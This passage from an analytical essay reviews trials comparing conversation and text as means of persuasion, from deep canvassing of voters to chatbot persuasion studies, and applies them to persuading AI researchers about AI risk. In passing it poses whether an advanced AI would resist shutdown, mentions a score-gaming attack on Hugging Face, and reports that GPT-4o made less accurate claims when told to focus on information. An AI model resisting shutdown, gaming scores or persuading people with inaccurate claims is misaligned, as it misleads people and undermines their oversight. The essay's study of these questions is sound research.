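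This result gives a sense of what Field's survey could have missed. Suppose the risk passages had moved researchers by the same quarter of a point on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Answers to that statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the effect would be about *d* = 0.2. Suppose also that 65 people read a risk passage, that 22 read the control, and that a person's answers before and after correlate at 0.8. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

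1.19 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) × √(1/65 + 1/22) ≈ 0.19 points.

In Field's survey, a difference had to be about 0.36 points, nearly twice its standard error, to count as significant. The survey had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25 points, so it could easily have found no significant effect even if researchers respond to text exactly as the public does.

Reading headlines takes little attention, whereas a call takes most of an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested reading that required closer to that much attention. They paid American adults to read excerpts from three articles, randomly assigning each person one of five packets. Sessions averaged 38 minutes, and they kept only participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Of those, 97 had read the "Doomsday"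 packet, which covered catastrophic risks and major harms from AI.

After reading it, these 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change than no change. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to AI risk. The questions on that topic differed before and after the reading, which may have obscured any change.

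The packets were randomly assigned, but this part of the analysis compares the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The other four packets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, so their readers could have served as a control group. Hou and colleagues instead used these packets to test whether describing AI in human terms matters, and found that it made little or no difference. For advocates, this suggests that a text's substance deserves more effort than its wording.

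AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 500 members of the American public. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The average rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. Twenty percent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest gave the same answer. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

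One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Only two of the real arguments did worse than it at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling, which again suggests that people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it changed their beliefs. In an earlier, smaller round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. The direction reversed when the counterarguments were removed. So a text's effect can depend heavily on whether it presents the other side, and a study that uses a one-sided article will probably make text look more persuasive than one that uses a balanced article.

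Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports a larger shift from an earlier study, published in 2023. Among 500 American and Dutch adults who saw a news article or a video about AI risk, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may come from asking people the same question before and after a warning, which makes the expected answer fairly obvious. The summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its own participants.

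A higher estimate of the risk may also not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about existential risk will not build the public movement needed to demand action on AI. Researchers, too, could change their beliefs without acting on them, since most of Gates's interviewees who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs reported no new action at work.

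### A talk with discussion at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 was between a written argument and a one-on-one conversation in format. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens to cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him on stage for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

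About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The shifts were largest among those who said they had known little about the subject:

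| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.) The pattern fits the idea that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, which is discouraging for anyone whose audience already knows the arguments. But the expert row contains two people, who described themselves as experts on the risk debate and weren't necessarily machine-learning researchers. The survey also asked about familiarity only at the end, so people who had just heard a surprising argument might have concluded that they hadn't known much beforehand. That would produce some of this pattern by itself.

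There was no control group, so there is only weak evidence that the event caused the shift, and even weaker evidence that the discussion did. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after such a talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the average would look too high. The answers were ranges, so a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points.

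Even if the event caused the whole shift, the 13-minute talk alone could have produced it. A third survey between the talk and the discussion would have helped to separate their effects. Most of the audience also only watched two other people discuss the issue. With 180 people and 13 minutes for questions, hardly anyone could raise their own objections, so the experience was closer to watching a film than to having a one-on-one call. The average rise of 6.4 points was about the same as the 6.8 points that Existential Risk Observatory found with articles and videos. The audiences and starting points were too different for a fair comparison, but nothing here suggests that adding discussion helped.

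### Different standards for conversations and texts

The usual comparison between conversations and articles is unfair because it judges them by different outcomes. Gates asked interviewees whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while Gates and Burns asked researchers whether they liked and agreed with the material. Comparing "half reported a lasting effect" with "they found it too philosophical" makes conversation look much better, but a researcher could find an argument too philosophical and still be lastingly affected by it.

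Field's test of text was stricter than either. It measured the difference between people who read a risk passage and people who read a control, counting only movement in the expected direction. That difference can easily be zero or negative, whereas the share of people who say an interview influenced them can't fall below zero.

The interviews look less impressive when judged by the standard used for the texts, because many of the interviewees who agreed with Gates may have done so before the call. Gates and Burns do not report asking their researchers months later whether the material had a lasting effect, so the texts can't yet be judged by the standard used for the interviews. Quite a few of the researchers might have said yes after three and a half hours with the material. They were authors from much the same conferences as the interviewees, so sending them the same two-question email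 would have allowed at least a rough comparison.

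## Deep canvassing and why its effects last

None of the studies of AI researchers so far has combined a control group with a follow-up months later. Political scientists have used both in trials of conversations with American voters, so these trials can test the claim in premise 3 that the effect of a conversation lasts. Most of them are trials of deep canvassing, a method the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed after the failed campaign against Proposition 8, a ballot initiative that made same-sex marriage illegal in California.

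### What happens on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe deep canvassing about unauthorized immigrants. The canvasser knocks unannounced, confirms the voter's name, asks for her view on a policy that affects these immigrants, and then asks what considerations she sees on each side. If she says something hostile, the canvasser shows interest in her reasons without criticizing them.

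The canvasser then tells a story about an immigrant he knows, or about himself if he is one, and asks the voter about a time when someone showed her compassion when she really needed it. She might remember a boss who kept her job open while she was ill. The canvasser asks questions that help her connect this with an immigrant's situation, hoping she will say something aloud that conflicts with her first answer. He waits until after this to address common misconceptions and explain why he supports the policy. At the end he asks whether the conversation changed her view, and why. The visit takes about ten minutes.

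Gates often argued with interviewees' answers as they came, whereas a deep canvasser holds back the arguments until after the stories.

### The retracted study and the Miami trial

The first famous evidence for deep canvassing was fraudulent. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, a 2014 paper in *Science* by Michael LaCour and Donald Green claimed that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser shifted attitudes for at least nine months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, found irregularities in the data while planning a similar study. Green retracted the paper after learning that LaCour had fabricated much of the data.

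Broockman told an interviewer that the retraction left the idea unproven rather than disproved (Chipman, 2016, *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes*). He and Kalla went ahead with their own trial in Miami, on prejudice against transgender people. They sent a survey to 68,000 voters and randomly assigned 1,825 of them to a conversation about either transgender people or, as a placebo, recycling, according to INDY Week.

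The placebo conversation lets researchers limit their comparison to people who opened the door in both groups. Canvassers can talk only to people who are home and answer, and these people may differ from those who don't. If nobody visited the control group, researchers wouldn't know which of its members would have answered.

The 56 canvassers reached 501 voters. Broockman and Kalla measured attitudes with online surveys that covered many subjects and had no visible connection to the visit. This avoids much of the politeness problem in Gates's interviews, because the voters did not report their views to the person who had just tried to change them.

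*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports that prejudice against transgender people fell after the visits and that the difference was still there three months later. Support for a law against discrimination also rose. Six weeks after the visits, the researchers showed voters a hostile television ad. Attitudes became less favorable right after the ad but returned to their level before it by the end of the three months, according to Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*.

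Broockman described the result as a decade and a half of change in ten minutes, because the shift was similar to the rise in Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. But averaged over the follow-up surveys, the effect on the trial's overall index was *d* = 0.16, below what psychologists call a small effect. Both descriptions can be right, because a shift in average opinion that takes a country many years can still be small compared with the differences between individual voters.

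### Conversations with arguments alone

Kalla and Broockman then ran three larger experiments with seven organizations that had never done this kind of canvassing. Their 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters, including those who got a placebo conversation. Here are the results beside those from Miami:

| Conversation | Average length | *d*, everyone who answered | *d*, those who gave a first opinion | Last survey |
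|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami trial, transgender people | about 10 min | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Experiment 1, immigrants: arguments and stories | 11 min | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3–6 months |
| Experiment 1, immigrants: arguments alone | 5 min | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.03 | 3–6 months |
| Experiment 2, transgender people: personal stories and a video | 10.5 min | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Experiment 2, transgender people: video story only | 7.7 min | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
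| Experiment 3, transgender people: personal stories by telephone | 6.6 min | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

The third column includes people who confirmed their name and then shut the door or hung up. The fourth column gives the estimated effect on people who stayed long enough to say what they thought of the policy.

Experiment 1 is the most relevant to the case for talking to researchers because it varied what the canvassers said. It ran in central Tennessee and in Fresno and Orange counties in California in the autumn of 2018, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned 7,870 voters to three groups of almost equal size. Canvassers planned to have the full conversation with one group, the same conversation without the stories with another, and a one-minute conversation about something else with the third. They reached 2,374 of the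 voters.

The conversations without stories were close to ordinary political canvassing. Canvassers still asked for the voter's opinion, corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments. On average over the following months, these voters' attitudes were almost the same as those of the placebo group (*d* = 0.02, *p* = 0.27). Based on that *p*-value, the true effect could be as high as about 0.05, so the arguments may have helped slightly. But the full conversation had a clear effect, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant (*d* = 0.06).

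The full conversation in Experiment 1 lasted more than twice as long as the one it was compared with, which could account for the difference in results. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the extra six minutes with more arguments would only have introduced a different confound, since those arguments might have been unusually good or bad. They also point out that the longer version in Experiment 2 did no better than the shorter one. This supports their case, but the comparison is imprecise and both versions contained a story, so extra time could still explain part of the difference in Experiment 1.

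### How big is *d* = 0.08?

With an effect of 0.08, a randomly chosen voter who got the full conversation would be more favorable to immigrants than a randomly chosen voter from the placebo group about 52 times in 100. If the conversation did nothing, that would happen 50 times in 100.

In the survey, voters in the full-conversation group strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies listed, compared with 29% in the placebo group. For a typical policy, then, canvassers had to reach about 25 people to gain one more strong supporter. That took more than four hours of talking, not counting time spent walking between houses or knocking on doors nobody answered.

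If AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would raise the average to 11.6%. Field's test of written passages would probably have missed even a larger shift. So a text could have worked as well on researchers as the full conversation worked on voters without Field finding a significant effect.

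Kalla and Broockman argue that a small average effect can be worth having in an election, where a campaign can talk to thousands of people and has few tactics that work better. They also warn against overstating the size of the effects they found. Their argument offers less support for a plan to spend an hour with each of 50 researchers.

### How much of the effect remained

In Experiment 1, the effect of the full conversation on policy views was *d* = 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the last survey, about four and a half months after the visit on average. For prejudice, the effects were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05, and the last of these fell just short of statistical significance. On both measures, roughly 70% of the one-week effect remained in the last survey. Each effect estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, so the true share could be much lower, or the effect might not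 have shrunk at all.

That 70% also leaves out whatever faded in the first few days, because the earliest survey began four days after the visit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of talking with a chatbot remained after a month, but it measured the initial effect right after the chat. We therefore can't conclude from these two results that the effects of human conversation last longer.

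The voters in Experiment 1 were not typical either. Kalla and Broockman mailed survey invitations to 217,600 people, and fewer than 4% took the first survey. Arkose's response rate was similarly low, but its respondents knew the subject was AI safety, while these voters had signed up for surveys and didn't know anyone would come to talk about immigration. About 70% of those reached in the full-conversation group stayed to the end.

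### By video and by telephone

Conversations with researchers usually happen on a screen, so it matters whether the effect depends on talking in person. In Experiment 2, some canvassers played a video on their phones and discussed it with the voter, without telling personal stories or asking for any. In the video, a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager who tried to make her use the men's restroom, and the other customers who took her side. The overall effect was 0.08, the same as when canvassers combined the video with exchanging stories. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a real difference, but a recording that was identical for every voter clearly worked.

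This result makes it less clear that advocates need conversation to persuade people. A recorded story can be reused as easily as an article. But the experiment didn't include people who watched the video alone, so the canvasser's presence may still have mattered, if only by getting voters to watch.

The effect was half as large over the telephone, 0.04, but much of the gap seems to come from people who ended the conversation early. Among those who stayed long enough to give a first opinion, the effect was 0.08 by telephone and 0.10 in person. The comparison isn't exact, because the telephone group consisted of voters whom canvassers had not reached at home or who lived outside the canvassing area. Still, these results give no reason to think that a Zoom call would be ineffective, and a researcher who has agreed to a scheduled call is much less likely to hang up in the first minute.

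### Abortion, punishment and climate

Broockman told Chipman that he and Kalla had run a similar study on abortion and found no effect. He warned against assuming the method works on every issue, and didn't know whether it would work on climate change or gun control. One of his guesses about why it worked in Miami was that many people absorb their political opinions without much thought, so a friendly conversation is the first time they really decide. If that is right, opinions on abortion may have been harder to change because more people had already decided.

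The same guess would divide AI researchers into two groups. Many in Field's survey barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence, and they may hold their views as loosely as the Miami voters did. A researcher who knows the argument well and has rejected it is more like a voter with a settled position on abortion.

The effects don't always last. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) tested conversations about jail and punishment against a placebo. Half of the deep canvassing conversations explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the justice system, and the other half left race out. One week later, both versions had raised support for putting fewer people in jail, but the effects held up poorly after voters saw an opposing message and after six months. By contrast, the effect in Miami lasted after a hostile ad, and an opposing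 ad made almost no difference to it in Experiment 2. An AI researcher persuaded on a call will go back to colleagues who disagree, so the result on punishment may be the more realistic guide.

Evidence on climate is thinner. Between February 2020 and March 2022, Neighbours United completed 796 deep canvassing conversations with residents of Trail, British Columbia, about a transition to renewable energy. The group reports that 264 people moved significantly, or 40.1% of those who could. The organizers made this before-and-after count themselves, from what residents told the canvassers. The 40.1% figure is about ten times the four-point gain in strong support in Experiment 1. The subjects differ, but a gap that large suggests that people who have just had a friendly conversation overstate how much it changed them, or that the scale is too loose. The same caution applies to the interviewees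 who told Gates that they had changed their minds.

Facts can sometimes persuade people in conversation too. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants read US residents a script about the scientific consensus in brief conversations, and the residents' beliefs shifted. The study had only 158 participants and did not use deep canvassing, but factual beliefs about climate change are closer to AI risk than prejudice is. This result is a reason not to conclude from Experiment 1 that arguments never work in conversation.

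Ordinary persuasion canvassing can also backfire. *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026) found that canvassers who argued against campaign finance reform may have strengthened support for it. The evidence was clearer that the visits made voters care more about the issue, both soon afterwards and in the long run. A similar effect could explain some of the "lasting effects" that Gates's interviewees reported, since a conversation can keep a subject on someone's mind without making the speaker's position more convincing.

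### Why the effects might last

In 2016, Broockman said the effects of deep canvassing last because it makes people think hard. Canvassers ask questions that take effort to answer, whereas voters only half-notice a mailed leaflet or a television ad, and the effect typically disappears within hours or days. Dave Fleischer, who led the Los Angeles program, similarly told The Assembly that voters later remembered that the canvassers were nice and "remembered what they told us."

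This is probably not the whole explanation, because the voter's own story doesn't seem to be an important part of the conversation. In three further field studies, reported in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) left out the prompts that asked voters to draw on their own experience. Hearing about somebody else's experience was enough to reduce prejudice durably, and the effects were no smaller.

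Hertel-Fernandez and Porter (2021), in *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations*, found much the same result online, with no one listening to the participants. They showed people a video in which a teacher talked about her union, and asked some of them to write about a similar experience of their own. The writing took about two and a half minutes and added nothing to the overall effect. The video alone may have worked slightly better, though that difference depended on how they analyzed the data.

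Respectful listening is another possible explanation. Kalla and Broockman argued in 2019 that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Changing your mind means admitting you were wrong, and it can feel like giving in to somebody else. A listener who doesn't judge makes this less painful. The theory is plausible, but Experiment 1 couldn't test it separately, because its conversations either included both the stories and the non-judgmental exchange or left out both.

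*Listen for a change?* reports a trial that did separate storytelling from listening. Trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The trial independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and whether the canvasser practiced careful, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and it still had an effect five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more, but it did not make them any more persuaded, and the story worked just as well without it.

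This also weakens the effortful-thinking explanation, because listening increased effortful thinking without changing persuasion. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, said in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that listening may play a more limited role in changing minds than people had thought.

That leaves the story itself. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs. A story about what happened to one person is harder to rebut, and the listener may not feel that anyone is trying to win an argument. This could explain why stories persuade, but it is less clear why the effect would still be there months later. The trials provide much stronger evidence that the effect lasts than evidence about why it does.

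Who tells the story seems to matter less than one might expect. In Experiment 1, canvassers who weren't immigrants also had a clear effect. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) draws its conclusion from eight experiments. But sharing someone's profession differs from sharing their age or ethnicity, so a machine-learning researcher may still listen more readily to a colleague than to an outsider.

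### How far this applies to AI researchers

The best reason to expect deep canvassing to work on researchers is the theory about self-image. Someone who has spent ten years making AI systems more capable has a lot to lose by conceding that the work may be dangerous. It is easier for her to concede this to a caller who asks for her view and takes it seriously than to one who opens by telling her she is wrong. Hobbhahn's impression that explaining worked better than trying to convert people fits this theory. But the listening trial tested the same idea on a subject where people also have pride at stake, and listening did not increase persuasion. Listening may still be worth doing because it makes people like the caller, and they might then want to talk again.

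The difference in subject is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI researchers. Kalla and Broockman asked voters whether they would mind living near undocumented immigrants and which policies they supported. These answers depend heavily on sympathy, which a story about one person can reasonably increase. Whether a very capable AI system would resist being shut down is a technical question about the future. A researcher can sympathize deeply with people who worry about this and still think they are mistaken.

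In the union experiment, the videos improved people's opinion of teachers' unions without teaching them which laws would hurt the unions. Some versions also increased support for policies that the unions had fought. In a second study, people rated one of those policies, a rule that unions must get members' permission before spending money on elections, as nearly "somewhat helpful" to unions.

Some stories about AI are also evidence. An account of the attack on Hugging Face gives a researcher a reason to take score-gaming more seriously, however vividly it is told. Such a story might change her estimate for the same reasons an argument would, and in that case we could learn little from the trials with voters about how well it worked or how long the change lasted.

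The result most relevant to premise 4 is that conversations without stories had no detectable effect, while adding stories produced one. In the conversations without stories, canvassers asked voters what they thought, addressed common concerns and gave arguments. If answering objections were what makes conversation persuasive, we would expect these shorter conversations to have had at least some effect. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because a volunteer with five minutes and a list of common misconceptions is a poor substitute for a specialist who spends an hour on one researcher's particular objection. But deep canvassing can't be used as evidence for the premise.

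The deep canvassing trials support the claim about durability in premise 3. On at least some subjects, a ten-minute conversation with a stranger can produce a small shift in attitudes that is still measurable months later. But the trials don't show that the effect lasts because it came from a conversation, because none of them gave a comparable group of voters the same story to read.

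## Trials that compare dialogue and text directly

In several newer trials, researchers randomly assign some people to a conversation and others to a text, then compare how much their opinions change. Deep canvassing trials leave out this comparison, which is the most direct test of premise 3.

In most of these trials the conversation partner is an AI chatbot, mainly because detecting a difference between the formats takes many conversations. In one comparison of about 3,550 people, described below, conversation was more persuasive than text by 3.6 points on a 0–100 scale, with a standard error of about 0.5. With 100 people, the standard error would have been roughly 3 points, and the researchers could easily have missed the difference.

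Human persuaders are expensive and have to be available when participants are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they had to be logged in at the same time as participants, and people assigned to a human were still less likely to get a partner. A chatbot is always available and can work from the same instructions in thousands of conversations. It can also write the text for the reading group, so both groups get their arguments from the same source.

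These trials are limited because typing to a chatbot isn't much like a call with a person. People don't have to worry about seeming rude to a chatbot, and it can't be a respected colleague. The trials can show what interaction adds to an argument, but little about what a likable or credible human messenger would add.

### The largest trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with British adults recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after an AI tried to persuade them. In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still receive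 their fee.

With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the short text moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with the control group. Conversation moved them by about 9 points, 2.94 more than the text. With the later GPT-4.5, the text moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation by 10.5, a difference of 3.60. With both models, the text had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

The article describes these advantages as 41% and 52%. The second is right, but the first doesn't match the article's reported effect for the text, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Either way, chance is very unlikely to explain the advantage. Dropouts don't explain it either. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that everyone who quit had kept their original opinion, conversation still led by 3.09 points with GPT-4o and 3.44 with GPT-4.5.

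So the first half of premise 3 has good support, at least for political opinions measured right after a conversation with a chatbot. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may be unwilling to sustain such demanding discussions outside a paid survey. Advocates who want to talk to researchers have a similar problem, because most of the researchers Arkose emailed never took a call.

### One month later

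Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first experiment again after a month and found that 36–42% of the effect remained. These figures cover only conversations with GPT-4o, among people who answered the follow-up. In the round of conversations that included a text group, the effect fell from 8.80 points to 3.17, leaving 36%. In a second round on a wider range of issues, it fell from 8.99 to 3.75, leaving 42%.

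The text's effect lasted better than conversation's. The article's supplement shows that it fell from 6.05 points to 3.00 after a month, so about half of it remained. Conversation's effect was then almost the same, at 3.17 points. If the text's effect had faded at the same rate as conversation's, conversation would have kept a lead of about one point.

The supplement also reports a direct test of the change, in which conversation's lead shrank by an estimated 2.84 points (*p* = 0.019), nearly all of the original 2.94. The estimates after a month are less precise than the immediate ones, with standard errors of 0.52 for conversation and 0.76 for text. If those errors are independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in favor of conversation to about 1.6 in favor of text. We therefore can't say that the formats are exactly equal in the long run, but there is no sign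 that the effect of conversation lasts longer.

This is a serious problem for premise 3's claim about durability. About three points of the conversation's effect remained after a month, but the effect of the text lasted too. For an advocate who wants a researcher to think differently next month, nine minutes of conversation had no clear advantage over a 200-word text that most people can read in about a minute.

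In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. None of them initially favored keeping support at its current level. One version of the chatbot tried to move people to that middle option, while another tried to make them feel confident in their existing opinion. About 33% of the first group moved toward the middle, compared with 9% of the second, and the difference was still significant a month later. This is good evidence that a short conversation can have a lasting effect, but without a text group, the trial can't show whether conversation works better than text.

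### Trials in which reading did about as well

Walter's second experiment, on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year, did include a text. About 840 Americans gave their opinion on a seven-point scale, and Walter again excluded anyone who chose the midpoint. He then assigned participants to chat with an AI, chat with another participant or read a list of arguments. Each human persuader held the opposite opinion to their partner and earned a $1 bonus for changing the partner's opinion. The AI and human persuaders had the same list of arguments as the readers, and their goal was to bring people closer to the middle.

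On average, readers moved 0.24 points toward the midpoint, people who chatted with the AI moved 0.14, and those who chatted with a person moved 0.10. According to the abstract, all three methods significantly reduced polarization, by about 10 percentage points, but the detailed results show no significant change among those who chatted with a person (*p* = 0.143).

The main comparison found no significant differences between the groups. In a further analysis that adjusted for starting opinion and other traits, text did slightly better than both kinds of chat, with *p*-values just under 0.05. This is weak evidence that text was better, because the analysis also adjusted for how much people said they had learned, which the format could itself have affected. It is stronger evidence that conversation wasn't much better than text, even though people enjoyed the AI chat more and felt that it addressed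 their concerns better.

The trial had no untreated group, so some of the change in answers may have nothing to do with persuasion. Some people whose real view was at the midpoint will have marked a 3 or a 5 by chance, and they would tend to move back when asked again. This should affect all three groups about equally, so they can still be compared. A more important limitation is that the goal was to make people more moderate. A list that gives both sides is naturally suited to that, but it may be less suited to convincing people of a one-sided claim such as the case for AI risk.

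Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no clear difference between dialogue and text either. In their study, conducted in Hebrew, 200 participants answered five yes/no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either discussed the questions on Telegram or read a short paragraph about each, and answered the same questions again. The discussion partner or writer was a person for half of the participants and a bot for the other half.

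When the partner was a bot, participants changed 19.2% of their answers after a live chat and 18.4% after reading. When the partner was a person, they changed 23.6% after a chat and 21.2% after reading. Averaged over both kinds of partner, the rate was 1.6 percentage points higher after live conversation. If we treat every answer as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for conversation.

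Live conversation may also have persuaded more people than the totals suggest, because Havin and Kleinman counted every changed answer, including changes away from the partner's view and changes that people would have made anyway on answering twice. They also found that in live conversations people were especially likely to change their answers after disagreeing with their partner, and to keep them after agreeing. Persuasion should produce this pattern, whereas random changes would occur in both situations.

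Other researchers have also found little benefit from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with recent smaller studies, citing *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a 2025 paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They give their own trial much more weight because it is larger. That is reasonable for the immediate effect, but their own results show the two formats nearly level a month later.

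### The same facts in an essay and a chat

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, took more care to keep the content the same across formats. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for using public transit, each with a supporting fact. Participants learned about one of the two topics from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. The software tracked which facts the chatbot had mentioned and did not let participants finish until the chatbot had mentioned all five.

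Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 11 (79%) said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 (29%) of the 14 who read an essay, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.012). Chatbot users were also more likely to believe more strongly that recycling or public transit works, but the gap was smaller (69% against 57%). The share who intended to do more was 29% in both groups.

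The 50-point gap in importance is by far the largest advantage for conversation in any of these trials, but it comes from the weakest measure. Alavi and colleagues asked people directly whether the session had changed them, much as Gates asked interviewees. People rated the chatbot as more enjoyable and engaging than the essay, which may have inflated their answers. With only 14 people in each group, the true gap could also be much smaller. The only follow-up, a quiz 24 hours later, tested what people remembered, not what they believed.

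Here are the results together. The figures in different rows use different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

| Trial | Sample | Subject | Text | Dialogue | Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | Thousands of UK adults | 10 political positions | 200 words | 9 min on average | Text 6.1 points, dialogue 9.0 | 1 month: text 3.0, dialogue 3.2 |
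| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | About 3,550 UK adults | Nearly 700 political positions | 200 words | 9 min on average | Text 6.9 points, dialogue 10.5 | None reported |
| Walter, second experiment | About 840 US adults | Immigration | List of arguments for both sides | Short live chat (6 min in the first experiment) | Text 0.24 points, AI 0.14, human 0.10 | None reported |
| Havin and Kleinman | 200 Hebrew speakers | 5 policy questions | 1 short paragraph per question | Live chat with no fixed length | Bot: text 18.4%, chat 19.2%. Human: text 21.2%, chat 23.6% | None reported |
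| Alavi and colleagues | 43 people, 15 of them in the game group | Recycling or public transit | Essay with 5 facts | Chat with the same 5 facts, up to 25 min | Topic more important: essay 29%, chat 79% | Knowledge quiz after 24 hours |

### Whether time and information explain the disagreement

Hackenburg and colleagues compared about one minute of reading with nine minutes of conversation, so their trial doesn't test whether an hour of conversation persuades people more than an hour of reading. Some of the immediate advantage of conversation may come from participants thinking about the subject for longer.

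Conversation also leaves room for more information, which seems to matter a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. That gain of about 2.3 points is not much smaller than the 2.94 points GPT-4o gained from conversing instead of writing a message.

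Comparing the eight instructions, they estimated that each additional checkable claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, it would take about ten extra claims to produce GPT-4o's lead over its own text:

2.94 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 10 claims

The average conversation across the experiments contained 5.6 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for about 1.7 points of the lead, even if the text had contained no claims. The number of claims therefore probably explains some of the lead but not all. This calculation is rough, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model. The eight instructions also differed in more than the number of claims they produced, so some of the 0.30 points may be due to something else.

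Packing in facts can also make arguments less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A machine-learning researcher is much more likely to notice a false claim about machine learning than a member of the public is to notice one about housing policy, and might then distrust the rest of the argument.

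The groups in Walter's second experiment received different amounts of content, even though everyone's arguments came from the same list. Walter later used GPT-4o to check the chats for ten common arguments about immigration, five on each side. The average AI chat contained 3.9 of them and the average human chat contained 2.2. If these were the arguments on the list, the people who read the text saw all ten. In that case, the text contained the most arguments and had the largest effect, followed by the AI chats and then the human chats.

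The differences among the three groups were not significant, so they can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that the amount of information matters more than the format. Conversation beat a 200-word message, which has room for only a few points, but the full list of arguments did at least as well as a chat that covered less than half of them.

Chance alone does not explain the difference between these two trials very well. In Walter's trial, readers moved 0.24 points. If conversation had the 48% advantage that GPT-4o showed, people who chatted with the AI should have moved about 0.36 points, but they moved 0.14, with a standard error of 0.06. The readers' result is uncertain too, so some of the difference could be due to chance, but the subject, the goal of moderation and the fuller text probably all contributed.

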